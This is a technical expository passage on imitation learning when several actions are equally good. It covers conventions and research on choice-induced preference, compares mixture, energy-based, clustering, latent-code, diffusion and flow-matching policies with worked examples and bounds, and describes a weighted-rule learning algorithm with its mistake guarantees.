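Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road with no rule about which side to keep to. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. If a share $q$ of oncoming drivers keep left, a driver passes safely with probability $q$ by keeping left and $1 - q$ by keeping right. The two sides are equally good only when $q$ is exactly one half. If 70% of drivers happen to keep left, keeping left is safe 70% of the time and keeping right only 30%. Drivers who notice this will move to the left, which raises $q$ and gives the rest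 more reason to do the same.

On Lewis's account, keeping left is a *convention* if almost everyone does it, everyone expects the others to do it, and everyone wants to do it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative, here keeping right, that people would have wanted to follow if the others did. All this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A convention can begin with a focal point, an agreement or chance. After that, precedent is enough to make it stand out.

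Lewis's own example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both would get a busy signal, and if both waited, the call wouldn't resume. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Having the other person ring back would have worked just as well, but a newcomer who treated the choice as still open would often have failed to get through.

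A convention therefore changes the acceptable set from {left, right} to {left}, although the road and the cars are the same. Something similar can happen between just two people. If a cyclist comes the other way every morning and has learned that the driver passes the obstacle on the left, passing on the right is no longer as good as it was.

### Does a pick turn into a preference?

Someone who picks an option for no reason may come to like it because they picked it. If so, the first pick would tend to turn a tie into a real preference.

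Jack Brehm's 1956 paper, *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, seemed to show that choosing between options changes how much people like them. Brehm asked women students to rate eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio, then let each student choose one of two to keep, and asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had started out close together. Many later experiments repeated this *free-choice* design. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

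M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise. Suppose a student rates the toaster and the radio at 5 each, but really values one of them at 6 and the other at 4. She chooses the one she values more. If her second ratings are accurate, the chosen product rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one falls from 5 to 4. The choice has changed nothing. It has only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed. In symbols, with $v_A$ and $v_B$ for the true values and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the first ratings,

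$$\mathbb{E}[\,v_A - v_B \mid r_A = r_B,\ A \text{ chosen}\,] > 0$$

whenever the ratings contain some error and the choice depends at least partly on the true values. Chen and Risen checked this by having people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, which could not have influenced them.

The objection doesn't apply if the choice reveals nothing about the person's existing preferences, so researchers tried to arrange such choices. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told people they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names would flash up too briefly to read, but showed them only meaningless symbols. People's ratings of a destination rose after they believed they had chosen it, but not when a computer had made the choice. In a follow-up with ordinary choices,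 Sharot and colleagues still found changed ratings two and a half to three years later.

For *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they saw the swapped pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Babies seem to show the effect too. In experiments by Alex Silver and colleagues (2020), infants who had chosen one of two equally attractive toys tended to avoid the other one later.

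In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Michal Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in total, that were designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem. The average effect of choosing on preference was about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect is therefore real but moderate, and most of the evidence concerns ratings of things like holidays and faces, so a driver who once passed on the left won't necessarily develop a strong preference for passing on the left. But when two options are truly tied, even a slight preference could decide the next choice, which could then strengthen the preference.

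### What a clone of a person has to get right

A probability for each option in each situation, $\pi(a \mid s)$, cannot capture all of this unless $s$ includes more than the facts that affect the options' value. To choose as a particular person does, a clone needs the layout of the options, because people may pick the right-hand item more often than an identical one beside it. It also needs the person's earlier picks, because picking an option once can make someone who has grown to like it more likely to pick it again, and someone who is deliberately spreading their risk less likely to. Finally, it needs the person's identity, since some people never switch and others switch all the time.

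A clone that only has to do the task can ignore position effects, personal habits and deliberate switching, as long as every option is still equally good. But it has to follow conventions that other people rely on. For example, if others have come to rely on the driver keeping left, a clone that passes on the right because both sides were once equally good will eventually be in the path of someone coming the other way.

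## First view: the policy must be able to represent several actions

Roboticists mostly attribute behaviour cloning's trouble with equally good actions to policies that can represent only one action, or one cluster of actions. On this view, the demonstrations and the log loss are both fine, and the designer only has to choose a policy that can represent more complicated distributions over actions.

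The main attraction of this remedy is that nobody has to write down a reward, list the acceptable actions or study the driver's habits. It could in principle serve both goals, because a clone that matches the expert's distribution of choices also matches the expert's value.

The same ten passes can train a safe policy if the policy is able to represent both actions. Suppose first that the policy is a single bell curve, and training can adjust both its centre and its width. The log loss is lowest with the centre at −0.4 and a variance of 0.84. A car that samples from that curve hits the obstacle 38% of the time. If the policy can instead combine two bell curves, one at −1 with weight 0.7 and one at +1 with weight 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the car hits the obstacle less than once in a million passes. The log loss also falls, from 1.33 to −0.77. (With continuous actions the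 loss can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.)

### Mixtures of bell curves

The two-curve policy is a small *mixture density network*, a method that Christopher Bishop described in 1994. For each of $K$ bell curves, the network outputs a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$, all of which depend on the situation:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(s), \sigma_k(s)^2\big)$$

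The weights add up to 1. To act, the policy picks a curve at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then draws an action from that curve.

The designer has to fix $K$ in advance, and several curves may end up on the same cluster of actions. These networks can also be hard to train. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) tested one on a simulated robot that had to push a block to a target. The mixture network always succeeded when it received exact positions, but only 10% of the time when it received camera images. With the same images, a policy trained with plain squared error succeeded 87% of the time.

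*Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) brings mixtures back by making each bell curve describe a whole action chunk, so that choosing a curve settles the route for that chunk. It adds a penalty for heavily weighted curves that overlap, and a rule that keeps the robot on its current route unless the evidence for another is much stronger. On Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy scored 77.3% with one curve and 80.3% with four. Adding the overlap penalty raised the score to 85.7%, and adding the rule for staying on a route raised it to 91.4%. The ability to represent several actions therefore accounted for only about 3 of the 14 points gained.

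Wu and colleagues also tested a task with two equally good actions. A robot had to put an object on either of two plates, and the 300 demonstrations were split evenly between them. In 50 trials the robot chose the left plate 31 times and the right plate 19 times, and every placement succeeded. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The robot, however, selects the candidate with the strongest support instead of drawing one at random, so small differences between trials presumably decided which plate it used.

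### Scoring actions

Florence and colleagues proposed a different kind of policy, which scores candidate actions instead of producing one directly. Their network takes a situation and a candidate action and returns a number called the *energy*, $E(s,a)$, which should be low for actions like the expert's. The policy then searches for the action with the lowest energy:

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a} E(s,a)$$

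Training compares the recorded action $a$ with $m$ counterexamples $\tilde a_1, \dots, \tilde a_m$, which are other actions that the training program generates:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{e^{-E(s,a)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-E(s,\tilde a_j)}}$$

Reducing this loss lowers the energy of the recorded action relative to the counterexamples. After enough passes on both sides of the obstacle, the energy is low at left and at right, and high where the obstacle is. This policy succeeded every time in the block-pushing task with camera images.

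However, always choosing the action with the lowest energy doesn't reproduce the driver's variety. A well-trained energy equals the negative logarithm of the action's probability, up to a constant. If the driver goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, the energy minimum on the right is therefore about 0.85 higher than the one on the left, and an exact search always returns left. To reproduce both choices, the policy has to sample actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{-E(s,a)}$.

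*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also links the counterexamples to unstable training. Fewer researchers now use the method, though *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) applied it to driving.

### Clusters and offsets

A network can choose from a short list more easily than it can describe a complicated probability distribution over actions. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts all the recorded actions into $k$ clusters with centres $A_1, \dots, A_k$, and writes each action as the nearest centre plus an offset, $a = A_j + \delta$. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes the recent observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each cluster.

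Training applies a variant of log loss to the cluster probabilities, and squared error only to the offset of the cluster that contains the expert's action. If left and right are separate clusters, an example of passing on the left has no effect on the offset for right, so any averaging is between actions on the same side.

In one test, a simulated robot had to push two blocks into two squares. The demonstration program chose at random which block to approach first and which square to use for each. The Behavior Transformer got both blocks into squares 71% of the time. Six other methods, including squared error and the energy-based policy, scored zero.

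A second test separates the two goals of cloning, doing the task and matching the variety in the demonstrations. Half of the 100 simulated driving demonstrations went left around a building and half went right. The Behavior Transformer reached the goal in 98 of 100 drives, 34 times by the left and 64 times by the right. A clone trained with squared error also reached the goal in 98 drives, but always by the right, so it had settled on one route instead of averaging the two. Although the Behavior Transformer could represent an even split, it appears not to have learned one. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 34 to 64 only about 0.3% of the time.

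Pearce and colleagues also point out that with too few clusters, the policy may lack an important action, and with too many, learning becomes difficult. They add that the centres come from the whole dataset, so some may be wrong for a particular situation.

### Hidden codes

Another approach gives the policy a hidden code $z$ that can stand for something like "go left". During training, an encoder sees both the situation and the expert's action and produces a code, and a decoder $f$ tries to rebuild the action from the situation and the code. When the robot is running there is no expert action to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a distribution called the *prior*, $p(z \mid s)$. The loss has two parts:

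$$L_\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(z,s),\,a)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z \mid s)\big)$$

The first part measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the action. The second penalises any difference between the encoder's codes, $q(z \mid a,s)$, and the prior. This keeps the codes in training similar to those the policy will draw later, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

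A strong penalty can erase the very information that the code exists to carry. Datres and colleagues prove that if $K$ kinds of action are equally likely and the decoder always recovers the right one, the code must carry at least $\log K$ nats of information about the action. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 of them. Two routes therefore need 0.69 nats and sixteen need 2.77. If the decoder may choose the wrong route with probability $\rho$, the requirement falls to

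$$b = \log K - h(\rho) - \rho \log(K-1)$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the information in one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho$. For two routes and a 10% error rate, $b$ is 0.37.

Keeping the routes apart adds a penalty of at least $\beta b$. If the policy ignores the code, the penalty is zero and the loss is $C$, the reconstruction loss of a policy with only one answer. Once $\beta$ exceeds $C/b$, the penalty for keeping the routes apart to that accuracy is larger than $C$, so a policy that does so cannot have the lowest loss.

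In a navigation task with two routes, $C$ was 0.459, which puts the limit on $\beta$ at 1.25, but the policy failed at much smaller values. It succeeded 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.01$, 90% with 0.1, 17% with 0.31 and never with 0.62. In a task with four routes, success fell from 94% at 0.01 to zero at 0.04, although the calculated limit was 0.365. Too small a $\beta$ also reduced success, to 77% on the two-route task at 0.001, probably because the encoder's codes had drifted away from those the policy draws when it runs.

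ACT, a widely used 2023 method for robots with two arms, has a default $\beta$ of 10. Datres and colleagues conclude that this is likely to produce policies with only one kind of action. The limit on $\beta$ depends on $C$, which depends on how the designer measures the actions and the reconstruction loss, so 10 may not be too large for every robot. But it is far above any value that worked in these tests.

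They also tried replacing the penalty with one that compares only the pooled codes from many demonstrations with the prior. The code can then identify the route without being penalised. But when the policy runs, it draws codes from the prior, and the decoder may not be able to use them. In one version, codes from the encoder led to valid paths 72% of the time, and codes from the prior only 57%.

### Diffusion

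Diffusion became the leading remedy in 2023, and *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still presents it as the answer to mode averaging. Pearce and colleagues use the standard form. During training, the program mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $z$:

$$a_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\, a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\, z$$

The number $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $\tau$ rises. A network $\epsilon$ receives the situation, the noisy action and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

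$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon(s, a_\tau, \tau) - z \rVert^2$$

To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise. At each step, it removes a little of the predicted noise and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

The loss is squared error again, so the network still learns an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced the noisy action it is given. When there is a lot of noise, those include passes on both sides. When there is little, a noisy action slightly to the left almost certainly came from a left pass, so the prediction moves it toward the left. Each run therefore ends on one side, and the random noise determines which.

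Chi and colleagues' diffusion policy predicts a chunk of actions, and the robot carries out only the first few before planning again. In one Push-T position that nobody had demonstrated exactly, the robot could go round the block on either side. The diffusion policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. A mixture policy and the energy-based policy favoured one side, and the Behavior Transformer failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, the diffusion policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. Researchers dispute how much of that gain comes from handling several valid actions.

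### Flow matching and the methods in use now

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion with a simpler recipe. It trains on straight-line blends of noise $u$ and a recorded action $a$:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,u + t\,a, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network learns a velocity $v(a_t, t, s)$ by minimising its squared distance from $a - u$, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the velocity in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

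For the ten passes, one can work out the velocity that training aims at. At a blend $x$ and time $t$, it is

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\bar a(x,t) - x}{1-t}$$

where $\bar a(x,t)$ is the average recorded action, weighted by how likely each action is to have led to $x$. At $t=0$ the blend is pure noise and gives no clue to the action, so $\bar a$ is the familiar −0.4. At $t=0.8$, a blend at −0.5 almost certainly came from a left pass, and $\bar a$ is very close to −1. If the policy follows these velocities accurately, starting noise below 0.52 ends at left and anything above it ends at right. In a standard bell curve, 70% of the noise lies below 0.52, which reproduces the driver's split.

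The small steps are essential because a single step from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives $u + (-0.4 - u) = -0.4$ for any noise $u$, which again puts the car into the obstacle. *IMLE Policy* (Rana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that flow matching with one step also produced averaged paths on Push-T.

Flow matching now generates the actions in several large *vision-language-action models*, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Examples include π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025), both from the company Physical Intelligence. Much current work is aimed at keeping the variety of actions without the repeated steps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 needed ten steps and 218 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Replacing the flow with their mixture cut the time to 76 milliseconds, and average success on 40 simulated tasks went from 96.75% to 97.25%.

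### How closely the richer policies match people

Pearce and colleagues measured both task success and resemblance to human behaviour. In their claw game, an action is a point in an image, given by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. A policy that divides each coordinate into bins and predicts the two separately can combine the horizontal position of one toy with the vertical position of another, and grab where there is no toy. Choosing among clusters of actions avoids this, but some of the cluster centres lay outside the toys. Of the methods they compared, only diffusion accurately reproduced the spread of valid actions.

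The second test used 566 demonstrations by people who controlled a simulated kitchen robot through virtual reality. Each person performed four of seven tasks, such as opening a microwave, and the data contained 25 different sequences of tasks. The third test used 45,000 recorded moments from one skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The player stood on a platform, fought off approaching enemies, and often had to choose whom to shoot first.

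The table shows the results with the strongest networks tried in each test. Diffusion-X runs some extra noise-removal steps at the end to clean up stray actions. Diffusion-KDE, the compromise described earlier, takes the candidate action in the densest group. The distances measure how far each clone's behaviour was from the human data, so lower is better.

| Policy | Kitchen: did four tasks | Kitchen: distance in task sequences | Counter-Strike: score | Counter-Strike: distance over 2 seconds |
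|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69% | 1.47 | 17.8 | 48.9 |
| Separate bins | 34% | 2.54 | 14.7 | 53.0 |
| Clusters plus offsets | 34% | 2.25 | 16.8 | 51.8 |
| Diffusion | 77% | 1.35 | 19.0 | 50.4 |
| Diffusion-X | 88% | 1.17 | 24.0 | 44.4 |
| Diffusion-KDE | 89% | 1.31 | not tested | not tested |
| Human | 98% | not given | 36.5 | 0.4 |

Diffusion did best in both tests, but squared error came second, ahead of two methods designed to represent several actions. Other parts of the system mattered at least as much. In Counter-Strike, a better image network raised the squared-error clone's score from 6.9 to 17.8, slightly above the 17.3 that Diffusion-X scored with the weaker network. Pearce and colleagues' energy-based clone never completed four kitchen tasks and scored 4.3 in Counter-Strike.

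Policies that completed more tasks did not always behave more like people. With a smaller network in the kitchen, Diffusion-KDE completed four tasks more often than plain diffusion (79% against 68%), but its task sequences were further from the human ones (1.60 against 1.31) because it used fewer different sequences. Guidance, a technique borrowed from image generators, did worse on both measures. At its strongest setting, completion fell from 63% to 8%, and the clone started with one stove burner 25% of the time, compared with 10% for people.

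None of the clones played Counter-Strike much like the human player. Over two seconds of play, the closest clone was at a distance of 44.4 from the human, while two samples of the human's own play were 0.4 apart. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn the distribution of actions at one moment, not how actions depend on each other over time. Diffusion was also slower. In Counter-Strike, Diffusion-X produced 18 actions per second, while the model trained with squared error produced 200.

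### Why smooth policies leak between the options

Even a good generative policy has trouble keeping many options separate. Diffusion and flow matching can both work as a fixed map from starting noise to an action. If the map is continuous, some of the noise between the values that lead left and the values that lead right must lead straight ahead. The map can keep this dangerous region small only by changing very steeply there.

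Datres and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let $L$ be the map's *Lipschitz constant*, the most by which it stretches the distance between two noise values. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between clusters of valid actions, $N$ the number of clusters that each receive a probability above $\tau$, and $B$ the probability of landing outside all of them. Then

$$L \cdot B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

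where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point with a share $\tau$ of the curve below it. Because $B$ cannot exceed 1, a map with a small $L$ can give substantial probability to only a few well-separated clusters.

For the driver, the gap between the two safe regions is 1. A policy that takes each side more than 25% of the time and hits the obstacle at most 1% of the time must stretch the noise by a factor of at least 16 somewhere. With sixteen routes, each taken more than 3% of the time, the same gap and crash rate require a factor of at least 51. Common techniques for stabilising training keep networks smooth, which limits this stretching.

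To test their theory, Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with known numbers of valid routes. *Circle* has two routes around obstacles, and *Sequential* has four, from two successive left-or-right decisions. *Radial* has sixteen goals arranged around the start, and *Corridor* has sixteen passages to the same end point. Each task had 1,000 demonstrations. The policy received one picture at the start and had to output the whole path, which it could not correct later. The table gives the share of successful paths for a policy with a single output and for four of the seven generative policies they tested.

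| Policy | Circle (2) | Sequential (4) | Radial (16) | Corridor (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden code with penalty | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Flow matching | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Flow matching on hidden codes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The single-output policy averaged the routes and failed every time. The seven generative policies learned nearly all the options, each completing at least 94% of the sixteen routes at least once. But about half of their paths were not valid routes, and their mean success rates across the two sixteen-route tasks ranged from 37% to 52%.

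The measured steepness of the maps fits this explanation. Relative to the gap between routes, the flow-matching policy stretched the noise by a factor of about 8 on Circle and 18 on Sequential. On Radial and Corridor, the factors were too low, at 2.6 and 1.7, and roughly half of the noise values between two valid routes led to an invalid path.

These results show that averaging is harmful, but not that a robot needs variety, because a policy that always took the same valid corridor would have succeeded every time. Ties like these may also be rare in practice, since Datres and colleagues found few situations with several distinct kinds of action in the standard simulated robot datasets they examined.

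### Does a richer policy just copy an accidental tally?

A flow-matching policy can represent any split between actions, including a wrong one. If a driver chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the demonstrations happen to record a 70:30 split, even a perfectly trained policy will copy 70:30 instead of 50:50.

Supporters of richer policies can reply that this problem comes from a shortage of data, which would affect any method. Even when no situation occurs twice, a network can pool similar ones, as the diffusion policy apparently did when it used both sides from a Push-T position that nobody had demonstrated. But pooling isn't guaranteed, and Yang's clone treated almost every choice as settled.

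A designer can also correct the tally directly, for example by adding 50 imaginary passes on each side to the ten real ones. The policy then goes left 52% of the time. If the driver goes left half the time, this lowers the expected log loss on new passes from 0.780 to 0.694, almost the lowest possible. If the driver goes left 70% of the time, it raises the loss from 0.611 to 0.679. The two changes are similar in size, and the ten real passes are weak evidence about which case applies.

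Rana and colleagues' method also evens out the tally, as a side effect of how it trains. For each recorded action, a one-step generator produces $m$ candidates, and training moves only the nearest one closer to the recorded action. The aim is for every recorded action to have some candidate near it, however rare that action is. Suppose that each candidate lands exactly on left or right, and ignore a refinement that discards candidates already very close to the recorded action. If the generator chooses left with probability $p$, the expected loss on the ten passes is proportional to

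$$0.7\,(1-p)^m + 0.3\,p^m$$

because a left pass has no candidate near it only when all $m$ go right, and the reverse. With two candidates, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$. With twenty, it is lowest at $p = 0.51$, so the generator treats the two sides almost equally.

That suits an indifferent driver but is wrong for one who prefers the left, and it can be dangerous when the rare action was a mistake. Under the same assumptions, a single bad pass among 99 good ones would get a probability of about 44%.

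Neither correction represents why both sides are acceptable, so each depends on the designer's assumptions or on what the driver happened to do. A driver who chose sides by tossing a fair coin would pass on the same side ten times in a row in about one of every 500 sets of ten. If all ten demonstrations go left, they contain no evidence that the right side is open, and even the most expressive of these policies can't learn it from them.

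## Second view: learn which actions are acceptable, not which were taken

A clone that never learns that the right side is open can still get past the obstacle every time by going left. On the second view, this is enough, and behaviour cloning has the wrong objective because it trains the learner to match the driver's actions rather than to find acceptable ones.

Joshi and colleagues, who make the strongest case for this view, argue that what counts as a good answer may be simple even when an expert's way of choosing among good answers is not. For example, a fairly short description can specify what makes a solution to a mathematics problem correct. Predicting which correct solution a particular student will write is much harder, because that depends on the student's training, taste and choice of words. A learner trained with log loss has to make this harder prediction.

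### Assumptions about the expert and about the task

Nobody can learn from a limited record without assuming something about where it came from. One option is to assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known list of policies, $\Pi$, while the reward can be anything. The alternative is to assume that the reward belongs to a known list, $\mathcal{R}$, while the expert can break ties in any way at all. In the simplest case the reward is always 0 or 1, so each entry in $\mathcal{R}$ is a *rule* that says which answers are acceptable for each question. (Joshi and colleagues write of questions and answers instead of situations and actions, but the mathematics is the same.)

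The guarantee for maximum likelihood from Foster and colleagues, given earlier for experts who always do the same thing in the same situation, makes the assumption about the expert. The version for experts who choose at random takes two steps. First, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the lowest log loss on $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

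where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second step turns closeness in choices into closeness in value. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the result is roughly

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{\log n \,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the reward varies among the actions the expert takes in the same situation. A driver who tosses a coin between two equally good sides has $\sigma^2 = 0$, because both sides earn the same reward. The first term, which shrinks slowly, then disappears. So in this bound, ties do harm through the size of $\Pi$, which grows quickly with their number, and not through the random choice itself.

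Suppose a driver regularly meets 1,000 different obstacles, all open on both sides, and has one of three habits at each: always left, always right, or a fair coin. There are $3^{1000}$ combinations of habits, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 1,099. Even without its constant and its factor of $\log n$, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1% only after about 110,000 demonstrations. But all of these policies are safe, so a learner that knew the rule "either side is fine" would need no demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues prove a result for an extreme case, in which there are infinitely many questions and every answer is correct. Any policy then earns the full reward, but no finite number of demonstrations is enough to reproduce an arbitrary expert's choices.

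They also show that when the expert takes only optimal actions, it is safer to make assumptions about the rules than about the expert. For each expert in a list of possible experts, one can write a rule that accepts whatever that expert might do. The list of rules is at most as long as the list of experts, and a learner that satisfies the true expert's rule earns as much as the expert. A method that works for short lists of rules therefore also works for short lists of experts. The reverse is not true, because a single rule with several acceptable answers is compatible with infinitely many experts.

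### Two ways in which maximum likelihood fails

In Joshi and colleagues' simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. The strict rule accepts only 0, and the lenient rule accepts both. Suppose the strict rule is the true one, so the expert always answers 0. A learner looks for the policy with the lowest log loss among policies that fit either rule.

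That policy answers 0 to every question in the record, but log loss doesn't constrain its answers to other questions. A policy that answers 0 to the recorded questions and 1 to every new one fits the lenient rule and has the same perfect score on the record as one that always answers 0. If nearly all future questions are new, the value of the policy that answers 1 to them is close to zero. This can happen however large the record is, because there are infinitely many possible questions.

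Many policies share the lowest log loss, and Joshi and colleagues prove only that some of them fail. A neural network trained on thousands of questions answered with 0 would almost certainly answer the next one with 0 too. This is because networks tend to give similar questions similar answers, not because that policy has a lower log loss than the ones that fail.

An obvious repair is to allow only one policy per rule, such as the policy that picks evenly among all the answers the rule accepts. The list of policies is then as short as the list of rules, but it may not contain the expert's policy. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts answers 1 to 11, a false rule accepts answers 11 to 20, and the expert always gives answer 11. The policy for the true rule gives each demonstration a probability of 1/11, while the policy for the false rule gives it 1/10 because it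 spreads its probability over fewer answers. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and the learner is right only one time in ten. More demonstrations only increase the false rule's advantage in likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that with more possible answers, the learner's value can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The learner in this example mistakes the expert's habit, which has nothing to do with correctness, for evidence about which answers are correct. The learner should instead give answer 11, which both rules accept.

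### Keeping score for every rule

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm generalises that idea. Questions arrive one at a time. The learner answers each, then sees one correct answer from the expert, and never finds out whether its own answer was acceptable. It keeps a weight $w(r)$ for every rule $r$, starting at 1, and always gives the answer for which the accepting rules have the largest total weight. After the expert answers, it updates each weight:

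- A rule that rejects the expert's answer gets weight 0.
- A rule that accepts both the expert's answer and the learner's keeps its weight.
- A rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's has its weight doubled.

Suppose there are four rules, which accept {A}, {A, B}, {B} and {B, C} respectively for the current question. Three rules accept B, two accept A and one accepts C, so the learner picks B. The expert shows A.

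| Rule accepts | Weight before | Accepts the expert's A? | Accepts the learner's B? | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | yes | no | 2 |
| {A, B} | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| {B} | 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| {B, C} | 1 | no | yes | 0 |

The total weight is now 3 for A and 1 for B, so if the same question comes up again, the learner outputs A.

The learner still can't tell whether B was a mistake. It was one if the true rule is {A}, but not if the true rule is {A, B}. The weights keep track of both possibilities, because the weight of any surviving rule is 2 raised to the number of mistakes the learner has made if that rule is true. Nor does the learner need to settle which rule is true, since both survivors accept A. (Whether anyone could settle it by watching the expert is a separate question.)

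The proof that this works is short. In any round, let $P$ be the total weight of the rules that accept the expert's answer but not the learner's, and $Q$ the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer but not the expert's. Doubling adds $P$ to the total, and removing rules subtracts at least $Q$. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so $Q \ge P$, and the total never rises above its starting value, which is the number of rules $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true rule never drops to zero, because the expert is always right, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

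$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

The learner makes at most two mistakes with four rules and at most 19 with a million, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many answers are acceptable. It makes no mistakes in both examples where maximum likelihood failed, because one answer satisfies both rules from the start.

Without the doubling, a learner that discards the rules the expert contradicts and follows the majority of the rest can make many more mistakes. Imagine 100 rules and a series of questions with two possible answers, G and W. The true rule accepts only G. The other 99 usually accept both, but on each question a different pair of them accepts only W. At the first question, 99 rules accept W and 98 accept G, so the majority learner chooses W. The expert's G eliminates only two rules, and this repeats until the learner has made 49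 mistakes in a row. With doubling, the true rule's weight reaches 4 after at most two mistakes, which is enough to make the learner choose G from then on. Joshi and colleagues show that, in general, the majority learner can make up to $|\mathcal{R}| - 1$ mistakes.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner stores the version of its policy from every round of training and picks one of them at random each time it answers. With an expert who is always right, the shortfall in value then falls in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations. If the expert sometimes errs, the algorithm can't eliminate a rule after a single contradiction, so it lowers and raises the weights more gently. An expert whose value is $\Delta$ below the best possible leads to a shortfall of about

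$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

relative to that expert. The approach is not entirely new. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a similar method in 2007, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be adapted to this problem, with the slower rate of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{R}|/m}$ even when the expert is perfect.

### What the list of rules costs

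The bound on mistakes grows slowly with the number of rules, but a straightforward program has to store and update a weight for every rule. If a neural network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each represents the rule, there are up to $2^{32N}$ rules, or about $10^{96}$ for just ten parameters. Joshi and colleagues expect that practical approximations exist, but leave open how to build them and whether the approach can replace behaviour cloning for language models.

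The list also has to contain the true rule, or something close to it. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the mistake bound to infinite lists of rules by replacing $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ with another measure of complexity. It also shows how badly the learner can do if no rule on the list is right, using an example with one question, three possible answers, and three rules, which accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}.

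Suppose that in every round the expert shows one of the three answers, each with equal probability. These demonstrations contain no information about which answer is best, but the learner has to say something, and at least one answer must make up a third or more of what it says. Call that answer 1, and let $p$ be the share of rounds in which the learner gives it. Now let the acceptable set, which the learner never sees, be {2, 3} whenever the expert shows 2 or 3, and {1} whenever the expert shows 1. The rule {2, 3} is wrong in a third of the rounds. The learner is wrong in a share

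$$\tfrac23\,p + \tfrac13\,(1-p) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13\,p \;\ge\; \tfrac49$$

of them. The learner falls behind the best rule by at least one round in nine, and no amount of data closes the gap.

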